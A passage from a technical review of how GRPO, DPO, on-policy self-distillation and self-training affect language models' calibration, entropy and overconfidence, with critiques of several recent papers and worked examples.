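The abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is too strong. Both methods lowered ECE, and only DPO worsened AUROC, which stayed about the same under GRPO. Both methods did much worse than supervised fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't show that they degraded reliability.

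Xie and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy. This fits BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, on which average confidence stayed at about 0.99 or 1.00 and accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.7%. It doesn't fit trivia without documents, which accounts for about a third of the total improvement in ECE even though accuracy barely moved. The paper gives confidence and accuracy for each tenth of the answers, sorted by confidence, and averaging these gives the overconfidence gap on that task:

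| Model (trivia without documents) | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.72 | 54.2% | +0.18 | 0.255 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 52.5% | +0.02 | 0.050 |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 54.4% | −0.05 | 0.191 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.00 | 0.172 |

On this task GRPO made the model underconfident on average. When the answers were sorted into tenths by confidence, the self-check assigned almost no chance of being right to the bottom five tenths, but between 14% and 44% of the answers in each were right. It assigned a confidence of 1.00 to the top four tenths, where between 79% and 96% were right. Reinforcement learning is usually described as a cause of overconfidence, which fits the errors in the top four tenths but not those in the bottom five.

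The rewards explain the pattern. GRPO also trained on self-check questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model says "yes" with probability $c$, its expected reward is $cp + (1-c)(1-p)$, which is highest at $c = 1$ when $p$ is above one half and at $c = 0$ when $p$ is below. Supervised fine-tuning on the same labels minimises log loss, which is lowest at $c = p$. In the GRPO results, confidence jumps from 0.01 to 0.96 between a group with 44% accuracy and the next one with 67%.

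The results don't show that verified self-generated answers caused the fall in ECE. On the four tasks with fixed options, the training answers were the datasets' own labels. On the generation tasks, Xie and colleagues used the first correct solution the model produced, but they added self-check questions about a mixture of solutions labelled right or wrong. Fine-tuning therefore trained the same probability that they later used to measure confidence. Filtered solutions alone would have given the model no wrong examples from which to learn when to say "no". A run without the self-check questions would separate their effect from that of the verified solutions.

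Part of the gain could also come from reducing the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because the self-check came after the model's own answer in the conversation.

The model's own verified solutions helped preserve its skill. Fine-tuning on them raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the grade-school mathematics problems lowered it to 83.1%.

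The better calibration was also useful in practice. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a trivia question only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which the starting model looked up documents only from 25% to 31%. For the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents.

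### Does a larger fall in entropy bring more overconfidence?

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied the entropy directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems under four settings. One used ordinary GRPO, two added bonuses of different sizes for high entropy, and one penalized high entropy. They then compared the average log probability per token in correct and incorrect responses.

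Before training, correct responses generally had higher log probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the difference. The changes were largest with the entropy penalty, smaller with ordinary GRPO, and smaller still as the entropy bonus grew. Ranking the four settings by how far entropy collapsed gives the same order.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation within one training run, because Jin and colleagues deliberately changed the entropy term and the effect followed in both directions. If the two orderings were unrelated, the four settings would fall in the same order in both by chance one time in 24. The result supports the claim that a model that loses more entropy in training puts more probability on its wrong responses.

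The result doesn't establish that the model became less calibrated. Part of it is nearly true by definition, because when entropy falls, the average log probability of the model's own responses has to rise, whether or not they are correct.

The narrower difference is also ambiguous, because log probabilities can't go above zero and the difference can shrink as they all approach it. Suppose correct responses average −0.20 per token and incorrect ones −0.40, and training shrinks every response's average to a tenth of its original value. The two averages become −0.02 and −0.04, so the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.02. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the responses are ranked, and their order is the same.

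Token probability also differs from the probability that the answer is right. A response with an average token probability of 0.9 might be one of thousands that lead to the same answer, or it might repeat a mistake from its first line with high probability at each token. High or low token probabilities alone therefore don't show that a model is miscalibrated.

To support the stronger claim, Jin and colleagues would need to test the starting model and the four trained models on the same new problems and report each model's majority accuracy, agreement among fresh samples, the gap between the two, and AUROC. The case would be convincing if the models that lost more entropy had larger overconfidence gaps at similar accuracy.

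The same paper has clear evidence that a model can become more accurate without losing entropy. Jin and colleagues ran GRPO with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its level before training. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

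Other training choices also changed entropy, even with the same verifier. GRPO normally limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, and loosening this limit from 20% to 28% made entropy rise during training. Training on about 600 problems lowered entropy further than training on all 17,000 but gave comparable accuracy. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and single-sample accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 for coding to +0.63 for instruction following.

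### Can the update rule alone cause overconfidence?

Confidence can stay warranted when an outside check selects the training data, at least when a model has to state the probability of an uncertain event. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of biology experiments. The model read about a gene and a set of cell characteristics, then stated a probability from 1% to 99% that suppressing the gene would strongly affect those characteristics. The reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual result. This reward is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true one, so in principle it should produce a calibrated model.

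Confidence did not stay warranted with standard GRPO, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.292 on new genes. When Bereket and Leskovec removed one step from GRPO, ECE fell to 0.036. Accuracy was 67% with the step and 68% without it. Two other reinforcement-learning algorithms that lack this step were also well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.038 and 0.040.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and the standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.90 and the model's group contains three predictions, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The three log rewards are about ten times as spread out if the event doesn't happen as they are if it does, so the division shrinks the penalty for a confident miss about ten times as much as the reward for a confident hit. The table gives the average size of the update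 to each prediction, where a positive number makes that prediction more likely in future.

| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| 0.95 | −0.01 | +0.96 |

Training favours the true probability without the division but strongly favours the overconfident prediction with it, and the problem gets worse as the predictions become more extreme. Bereket and Leskovec also ran a simulation with 20 kinds of events whose probabilities they had set. The model trained with standard GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every event more likely than not and 0.01 for every event less likely than not.

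*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. In a large group, the division has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For a yes/no event with closely clustered predictions, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds, as in the formula given above for repeated filtering. If an event has a 70% chance and the model correctly predicts 0.70, the target is 0.84, and by the time the model reaches 0.84 the target has moved to about 0.93. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another, so overconfidence isn't inevitable.

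Ye and colleagues found too much sharpening in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news archives and forecast real events. Before training, the model had a Brier score of 0.731 (summed over all outcomes, so the maximum is 2, and lower is better). With a log reward, standard GRPO, which includes the division, worsened the score to 0.779, while training without the division improved it to 0.687. The difference in accuracy between the two trained versions was not statistically significant, and most of the difference in Brier score came from reliability, not resolution. This is a useful replication because the model is much larger and the task is quite different.

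*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) provides similar but less direct evidence. Removing the division improved Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. The score measures whether a model's stated confidence reflects its own uncertainty, not whether it matches the model's accuracy.

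None of this explains overconfidence in ordinary training on mathematics, where the reward is 1 or 0 and every answer in a group is checked against the same correct answer. The division therefore scales every update for a question equally and changes only how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$.

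With two possible answers, the average push on a question is proportional to $p(1-p)$ if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if it does. The division reduces how much larger a push the model gets from a question it solves half the time than from one it solves 99% of the time, from about 25 times as large to about five. Standard GRPO, which includes the division, therefore gives relatively more weight to questions the model has nearly mastered. That might add to the sharpening, but the forecasting experiments don't show whether it does, because they tested a different mechanism. For the same reason, Jin and colleagues are too quick to present their narrowing log probabilities as agreeing with Bereket and Leskovec.

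### Using the outside check to train confidence

A verifier can also grade the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues asked the model for an answer and a stated confidence $q$, and subtracted the squared error of the confidence from the reward for a correct answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr],$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

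The choice of penalty matters because a log penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that states its confidence honestly would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on an answer with an even chance of being right, but 0 on one that is certainly wrong and has a stated confidence of zero.

With the squared penalty, HotpotQA accuracy was 62.1%, about one point below the model trained only for correctness, and ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for that model. On the six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46. Training confidence directly improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but the benefit was again smaller than on questions like those in the training data.

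Ma and colleagues instead rewarded stated confidence separately, so that training it would not interfere with learning to solve problems. The target for confidence combined whether the particular answer was right with the share of the eight sampled answers that were right. Compared with GRPO alone, average accuracy on their mathematics benchmarks was about the same, at 60.8%, and the ECE of stated confidence was 0.128 instead of 0.372.

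## What happens when the teacher has already seen the answer?

Accuracy can rise a lot, at least on questions like those in the training data, and the model's stated confidence usually rises towards 100%. In the main experiments so far, accuracy rose more than confidence did, so overconfidence fell. But if stated confidence is near 100% for every answer, users can't use it to decide which answers to check.

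### How on-policy self-distillation works

On-policy self-distillation, described at the start of this reference, uses a student copy and a teacher copy of one model. The teacher's prompt includes privileged context, which is information the deployed model won't have, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The method is "on-policy" because training compares the two copies on text the student wrote.

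Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the student has written "17 × 24 = 4". It puts 0.50 on "0" as the next digit, which leads to the right answer, and 0.50 on "1". The teacher has 408 in its prompt and puts 0.99 on "0". The usual measure of their disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

which is 2.33 bits here with the student's probabilities as $p$ and the teacher's as $q$. Training reduces the sum of these divergences over the whole answer. The student therefore gets a correction at the exact digit where it was unsure, whereas a verifier's reward is a single number for the whole answer.

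Two versions of the method appear in most of the experiments below. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) puts a demonstration from the dataset in the teacher's prompt. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) samples several answers from the student and gives the teacher either one that a verifier accepted or other feedback on the student's attempt.

### Why the teacher's certainty doesn't suit the student

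Near-certainty is justified for a teacher with the solution in its prompt, but it may not be for the student, which has to answer without the solution.

In the filtering example from the previous section, A is right for 60% of the questions and B for the rest. The student can't tell the questions apart, so it puts 0.60 on A for all of them. If a solution in the prompt multiplies the teacher's odds of the right answer by 99, the teacher puts 0.993 on A when A is right and 0.985 on B when B is right. The student can't copy both, and the compromise it reaches depends on the direction of the divergence used in training.

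Forward KL puts the teacher's probabilities first, as $p$, and the best compromise is the average of those probabilities, which is 0.60 on A. Reverse KL puts the student's probabilities first, as in the arithmetic above, and the best compromise averages the teacher's log odds, which gives 0.79 on A. If the teacher then gets the student's new weights and the process repeats, the odds of A grow by a factor of 2.5 each round.

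| Training | Confidence in A | Top-answer accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 60% | 0 | 0.97 |
| Forward KL | 0.60 | 60% | 0 | 0.97 |
| Reverse KL, one round | 0.79 | 60% | +0.19 | 0.74 |
| Reverse KL, three rounds with an updated teacher | 0.96 | 60% | +0.36 | 0.25 |

A real student can tell many questions apart, and the teacher's token-by-token corrections can raise its accuracy by helping it tell more of them apart. The example covers only the part of the teacher's certainty that the student cannot learn to justify, because it doesn't see the answer.

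### What the theory proves and what it assumes

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce use three propositions to argue that this kind of training makes overconfidence unavoidable. Let $X$ be the question, $Z$ the privileged context, and let $R$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The student's chance of being right is $\mu(X)=P(R=1\mid X)$, and the teacher's is $\mu_T(X,Z)=P(R=1\mid X,Z)$.

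Their opening proposition is that the student can't work out the teacher's chance of success from the question. If $Z$ carries information about $R$ that $X$ lacks, no function of $X$ alone equals $\mu_T(X,Z)$. The best guess under squared error is $\mu(X)$, and its average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\bigr] > 0 .$$

This is a fact about information and holds under any training method. It allows for a harmless outcome, since a student that settled on the best guess would be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues also claim that training instead makes the student memorise the teacher's confidence case by case, but the proof doesn't cover that claim.

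The next proposition is about entropy. Let $Y$ be the text of an answer. If the privileged context carries information about $Y$ beyond the question, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y\mid X,Z)\bigr] < H(Y\mid X),$$

so the teacher's entropy is lower, on average, than the entropy that remains when only the question is known. But the right-hand side describes the average of the teacher's distributions over all contexts, which can differ from what the student does without any context. Suppose the student in the example had started with 0.99 on A. The teacher would put almost 1 on A when A is right and 0.50 on each answer when B is right, an average of 0.80 on A. Moving to that average would raise the student's entropy.

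The argument that the student must sharpen therefore depends on reverse KL, which tends to concentrate probability on the teacher's favoured outputs. However, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the paper introducing SDFT describes reverse KL while its code uses forward KL. If Zhang and colleagues kept forward KL in their SDFT runs, this explanation wouldn't apply to those runs.

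Their last proposition is about optimism. If the training contexts are helpful, meaning that they never lower the teacher's average success on a question and sometimes raise it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z)-\mu(X)\bigr] > 0 .$$

A student that copied the teacher's chance of success would be too optimistic, even on average over contexts. In the opening proposition, the teacher's success averages out to the student's, so that proposition and this case can't describe the same set of contexts.

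The weak point in this argument is that $\mu_T$ is the success rate of answers the teacher would write, but in training the teacher assesses an answer the student has written. If that answer is wrong, a teacher with the solution in its prompt should give it low confidence. Zhang and colleagues assume that the teacher still puts most of its probability near 1.0. They may be right, but possibly just because the teacher copies the number from its prompt. In their example of an SDFT prompt, the demonstration ends with "Confidence: 1.0".

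### Did distillation widen the overconfidence gap?

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry and on tool use, in which the model has to pick the right software function for a request and fill in its inputs. After each answer, the model stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The last column below shows the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which Zhang and colleagues call strict pairwise ranking. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties.

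| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap (points) | ECE | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | None | 31.0% | 0.897 | +58.7 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| Qwen, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | +48.1 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| Qwen, chemistry | SDPO | 80.6% | 0.935 | +12.9 | 0.157 | 0.571 |
| Qwen, tool use | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | +32.4 | 0.324 | 0.396 |
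| Qwen, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.996 | +32.0 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDPO | 66.2% | 0.973 | +31.1 | 0.298 | 0.504 |
| Olmo, chemistry | None | 33.8% | 0.831 | +49.3 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2% | 0.882 | +43.0 | 0.429 | 0.397 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDPO | 63.0% | 0.949 | +31.9 | 0.286 | 0.505 |
| Olmo, tool use | None | 54.4% | 0.911 | +36.7 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.981 | +30.5 | 0.304 | 0.503 |
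| Olmo, tool use | SDPO | 68.0% | 0.985 | +30.5 | 0.314 | 0.494 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller after distillation than in the untrained model in all eight comparisons, although they write that distillation widened it. ECE was also lower in all eight. For Qwen on chemistry, SDFT raised confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, so the gap fell by 10.6. Qwen's gap barely changed on tool use.

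Mean confidence did rise in every comparison, even though it was already far above accuracy. A good method would have lowered it. Two of the SDPO results need some caution, because the expected calibration error (ECE) is smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy for Qwen on tool use and for Olmo on chemistry. That is impossible when both are computed on the same set of answers, so the two numbers probably come from different samples.

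The results don't show that the privileged context caused the remaining overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the previous section, which has no teacher. GRPO produced a higher ECE than SDPO in three of the four comparisons. For Olmo on chemistry, for example, ECE was 0.353 with GRPO and 0.286 with SDPO. A model can evidently become about this overconfident without a teacher that has the solution.

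They also gave the chemistry questions to twelve models from other developers and found what they call a "scaling law of miscalibration". Gemini 3.1 Pro fits that description, with a mean confidence of 0.997 and an accuracy of 71.9%. But mean confidence was close to accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.838 and 83.8%) and GPT-5.2 (0.608 and 63.3%). These models went through many kinds of training, much of it undisclosed, so the differences between them are weak evidence about self-distillation.

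### How ranking can collapse while ECE stays the same

The most worrying result in the table is for Qwen on tool use. After SDFT, strict ranking fell from 0.396 to 0.085, while ECE barely changed, from 0.324 to 0.321.

Both can happen when nearly all confidences are close to 1. ECE is then roughly the share of wrong answers, and small differences in confidence hardly affect it. Suppose a model gets 46 of 68 questions right, stating 1.00 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, and the ECE is 0.31 if both confidences fall in the same bin. If training raises the confidence of the wrong answers to 1.00, the ECE becomes 0.32, but the strict ranking score drops from 1 to 0. Users can then no longer find the mistakes by looking for answers with confidence below 1.00.

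The real test seems to have been about this small, since the SDFT accuracies on tool use all correspond to whole numbers out of 68. If so, the gain in accuracy from 64.7% to 67.6% was two questions. The trained model's results would fit 63 answers at 1.00 and five at 0.95, with two of those five wrong. That pattern gives a strict ranking of 0.085, a mean confidence of 0.996 and an ECE of 0.32.

Strict ranking makes the drop look larger than AUROC would, because a pair that goes from a slight preference to a tie loses all its credit. The trained model's AUROC can't be above 0.54, whatever the pattern of ties, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes. The untrained model's AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, so we can't tell how large the drop was.

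Discrimination, as measured by strict ranking, rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell in two. It improved in all four SDPO models, and Qwen's score on chemistry rose from 0.307 to 0.571.

### Transfer to a different task

The gap narrowed when models were trained and tested on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also tested each SDFT model on the task it had not been trained on.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Gap before | Gap after |
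|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Tool use | Chemistry | +6.4 | +5.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Olmo | Tool use | Chemistry | +7.2 | −0.9 | 49.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen | Chemistry | Tool use | +2.0 | +1.5 | 32.4 | 32.9 |
| Olmo | Chemistry | Tool use | −3.9 | −4.4 | 36.7 | 37.2 |

The gap was wider than the untrained model's in all four cases, but the difference was meaningful only for Olmo on chemistry. Training Olmo on tool use made it more confident about chemistry but no better at it. Damani and colleagues' experiments in the previous section gave the same result with an ordinary correctness reward, so this too may have little to do with privileged context.

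Training on one task after the other reduced discrimination more. When Qwen trained on chemistry and then on tool use, its strict ranking on tool use was 0.000, meaning that no right answer had higher confidence than any wrong one.

### A remedy that tests the proposed cause

If the student becomes overconfident by copying the teacher's stated confidence, changing only that number should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried this with CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation). The student answers each training question eight times, and a verifier counts the share of right answers. That share replaces the stated confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt. The reasoning stays the same, and training proceeds as usual.

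With SDFT on tool use, Qwen's mean confidence fell from 0.996 to 0.699, within a point of its accuracy, and strict ranking rose from 0.085 to 0.555, with no loss of accuracy. On chemistry, ECE fell from 0.486 to 0.266, but the model became underconfident by 11.8 points. The correction worked less well for Olmo with SDPO on chemistry, where the model was still overconfident by 22.7 points.

So the confidence target clearly matters, and a model can keep the accuracy it gained from the teacher without keeping the teacher's certainty. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the overconfidence, because it makes two changes at once. It removes a confidence value near 1 from the teacher's prompt, and it adds a direct measurement of how often the student is right. That measurement would probably improve calibration even if the model had become overconfident for another reason. A run that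 only deleted the confidence from the demonstration would separate these effects.

One variant suggests that access to the solution does not in itself harm calibration, and can support good calibration when the informed copy of the model grades the student's answers. Instead of using a verifier, Zhang and colleagues had the informed copy write a reference answer, and set the student's target to the share of the student's own answers that agreed with that reference. ECE was almost as low as with the verifier, at 0.271 compared with 0.266 on chemistry and 0.240 compared with 0.228 on tool use.

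Zhang and colleagues describe the remedy as "generalizing robustly", which is too generous. After training on tool use, Qwen had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry, much better than 0.599 with plain SDFT. But after training on chemistry, its mean confidence on tool use was 0.954 at an accuracy of 64.7%, so nearly all of the original overconfidence remained.

### What happens to doubt in the reasoning

The statement of confidence at the end of an answer is only a few tokens long, and the teacher also influences the reasoning before it. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how models express doubt in that reasoning, with words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

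The researchers took 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually got wrong and varied how much of the solution they included in its prompt. They then counted how often ten such words appeared in its responses.

| In the prompt | Share right | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution, without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
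| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The number of doubt words fell mostly because responses got shorter, but doubt words also became less frequent, dropping from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5. This is reasonable for the copy with the solution in its prompt, because the solution leaves little uncertainty.

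Imitating that style greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses it had written without help, and separately on 800 correct responses it had written with the full solution in view. On the AIME24 competition problems, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on those written with the solution in view. On MATH500, a broader and easier set, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. Checking the answers would not have revealed the problem, because every response in both training sets was correct.

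On-policy training did similar harm. SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt lowered the model's accuracy by about 40% on AIME24 and about 15% on another set of competition problems. GRPO raised both accuracies slightly. Leaving the reasoning out of the teacher's copy of the solution reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

Shorter responses alone could explain these losses. To test whether expressing doubt also matters, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with an added penalty on the ten words, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that discouraging these words can reduce accuracy, but the penalty also shortened the responses, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

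In earlier work, SDPO had improved accuracy in chemistry, and Kim and colleagues think the difference lies in how familiar the test questions are. The chemistry set has only six main types of problem, and the test questions are of the same types as the training questions. When they trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. On unfamiliar competition problems, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, even after training on the full set of about 14,000. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry questions come from the same collection, so their largest accuracy gains, which shrank the gap most, may depend on this familiarity.

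Kim and colleagues measured accuracy, response length and doubt words, but not calibration. A count of doubt words is a poor substitute. A model can write "wait" many times and still finish with complete confidence, or be right every time without writing it. Their results give a reason to expect overconfidence on unfamiliar problems, because a large fall in accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy unless confidence falls as far. Checking this would require measuring the model's confidence on the same competition problems before and after training.

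### How the choice of divergence governs entropy

The worked example suggested that, with the same teacher and questions, forward KL would leave the student's entropy unchanged and reverse KL would lower it. Zucchet and Linderman studied the choice between the two in theory and in real training.

For forward KL they prove an exact rule. Once training has reached a point where small changes no longer help,

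$$\bar H(\text{student}) = \bar H(\text{teacher}) + \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}),$$

where the bars denote averages over the training contexts. The student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the amount of disagreement that training could not remove. In the example, the teacher's average entropy is 0.08 bits and the remaining divergence is 0.89, which add up to the student's 0.97. For reverse KL there is no such rule. It usually leaves the student with less entropy than the teacher, but can do the opposite when the teacher is very hard to imitate.

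The rule's right-hand side is the student's log loss on tokens drawn from the teacher, so the rule is closely related to the earlier comparison of entropy with log loss. A student trained to this point with forward KL therefore passes that test on average when the teacher's outputs are treated as the correct answers. If the teacher is nearly always right, this is close to real calibration on the training questions, but it doesn't guarantee calibration on new ones.

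Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, starting from SDPO's default settings and changing one at a time. The default divergence is halfway between forward and reverse KL. Entropy fell further as they moved the divergence closer to reverse KL, and it collapsed with pure reverse KL. Entropy also collapsed at the default divergence when the teacher always had the student's latest weights, because each loss of entropy in the student lowered the next teacher's entropy too. Making the teacher a slow-moving average of the student's weights prevented this.

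Each chemistry setting had only one run, but a smaller model trained on grade-school mathematics showed a similar pattern over three runs per setting. In a longer mathematics run, training with pure forward KL left the model with much more entropy than it started with, and every other setting left it with less.

Kim and colleagues got a different result for the slow-moving teacher. In their mathematics experiments, it shortened responses and reduced accuracy more than a teacher that never changed, even though it moved at the same rate as in the chemistry study. The two studies used different tasks and measurements. The chemistry study tracked entropy, while Kim and colleagues tracked length and accuracy. A teacher that moves slowly enough to preserve entropy in a short chemistry run may still harm performance on harder problems.

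In the chemistry runs, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings, as long as entropy didn't collapse. A developer could therefore get quite different entropy curves from models with similar accuracy just by changing the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman recorded entropy and accuracy but not calibration, so it is unclear which of those models had the right confidence. The high-entropy models might be well calibrated or too cautious. Sampling each model several times on the 210 chemistry questions already used to measure accuracy, which have known answers, would be enough for a first estimate of its overconfidence gap.

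## What happens when the model's own outputs are the only signal?

The model usually becomes more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate. Accuracy rises if the answers it already favours tend to be right, but a signal made only from its own outputs can't show whether they are. Training can improve calibration without an outside check if it changes only the model's stated confidence, not its answers.

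### Training on unselected samples

Confidence can rise even when nobody selects or scores the outputs. Suppose a model draws $n$ random answers to a question, and we refit it so that its new probabilities equal the shares among those $n$ answers. Each sample is right as often as the old model was, so the expected probability of the right answer stays the same. But the answers become less diverse. Measure diversity as the chance that two random answers differ:

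$$D = 1-\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Two answers from the new model are copies of the same training sample with probability $1/n$, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they go back to two independent answers from the old model and differ as often as before. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{new}}] = \left(1-\tfrac1n\right)D_{\text{old}} .$$

With a 60/40 split between two answers, diversity $D$ starts at 0.48, and refitting to ten samples lowers it to 0.432 on average. The mean confidence in a randomly drawn answer is $1-D$, so it rises from 0.52 to 0.568. If the model was calibrated at the start, drawn answers are right 52% of the time on average before and after refitting.

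| Rounds of refitting to ten samples | Expected diversity | Mean confidence in a drawn answer | Single-sample accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.52 | 52% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.57 | 52% | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.72 | 52% | +0.20 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.94 | 52% | +0.42 |

The model's top answers become less accurate. In a single round, chance puts the less likely answer ahead on about 17% of questions and produces a tie on another 20%. If we break ties at random, top-answer accuracy falls from 60% to about 55%, while mean confidence in the top answer rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The same arithmetic describes genetic drift, in which a small population loses variants of a gene by chance.

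How fast a language model loses diversity depends on how much it generalises. If it memorises one sampled answer per question, then $n = 1$ and it loses all its diversity in one round. If it treats 1,000 questions as the same, it learns the overall answer frequencies from all 1,000 samples and loses only about 0.1% of its diversity per round. Generalisation may be why Sumit and colleagues saw no fall in entropy when they sampled from the model's full distribution and trained on each answer only once.

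In practice, training moves a model's parameters by small steps and doesn't set its probabilities directly. Yanxing Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyse this version. At each step the model draws $m$ responses and moves its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that makes them more probable:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i),$$

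where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The expected step is zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The parameters therefore wander without a preferred direction. The theorem assumes that entropy is concave along every possible step, which means that its curve bends downwards, so random steps lose more entropy in one direction than they gain in the other. Expected entropy then can't rise. If the curvature is at least $\mu$,

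$$\mathbb{E}[H_{k+1}] \le H_k - \frac{\mu\,\eta^2}{2m}\,F,$$

where $F$ is the average squared length of the gradient for one response. Doubling the number of samples halves this guaranteed loss, much as a larger $n$ slows the loss of diversity in the simpler example.

The concavity assumption can fail even in a simple model with two answers and one parameter, the log odds between them. Entropy is concave in that parameter only until the split reaches about 82/18. At 95/5, small random steps would raise expected entropy slightly. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that entropy falls at every step, although Yanxing Huang and colleagues describe the long-run trend as deterministic.

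They also tested the theorem with the sign reversed, so that training made every sampled response less probable. The theorem still predicts that entropy will fall, because the average step is still zero, though one might expect a rise since training now mostly penalises the responses the model gives most often. With an 80/20 split between two answers, training penalises the favoured answer four times out of five, lowering its log odds by 0.2 units each time. One time in five, it penalises the other answer and raises those log odds by 0.8. Entropy should therefore rise slightly at most steps and occasionally drop a lot.

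Yanxing Huang and colleagues report this pattern for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The test is clever because the usual explanation of entropy collapse, that probable responses get reinforced more often, would predict the opposite. But they used one random seed and didn't measure calibration, and their theory covers only the training questions.

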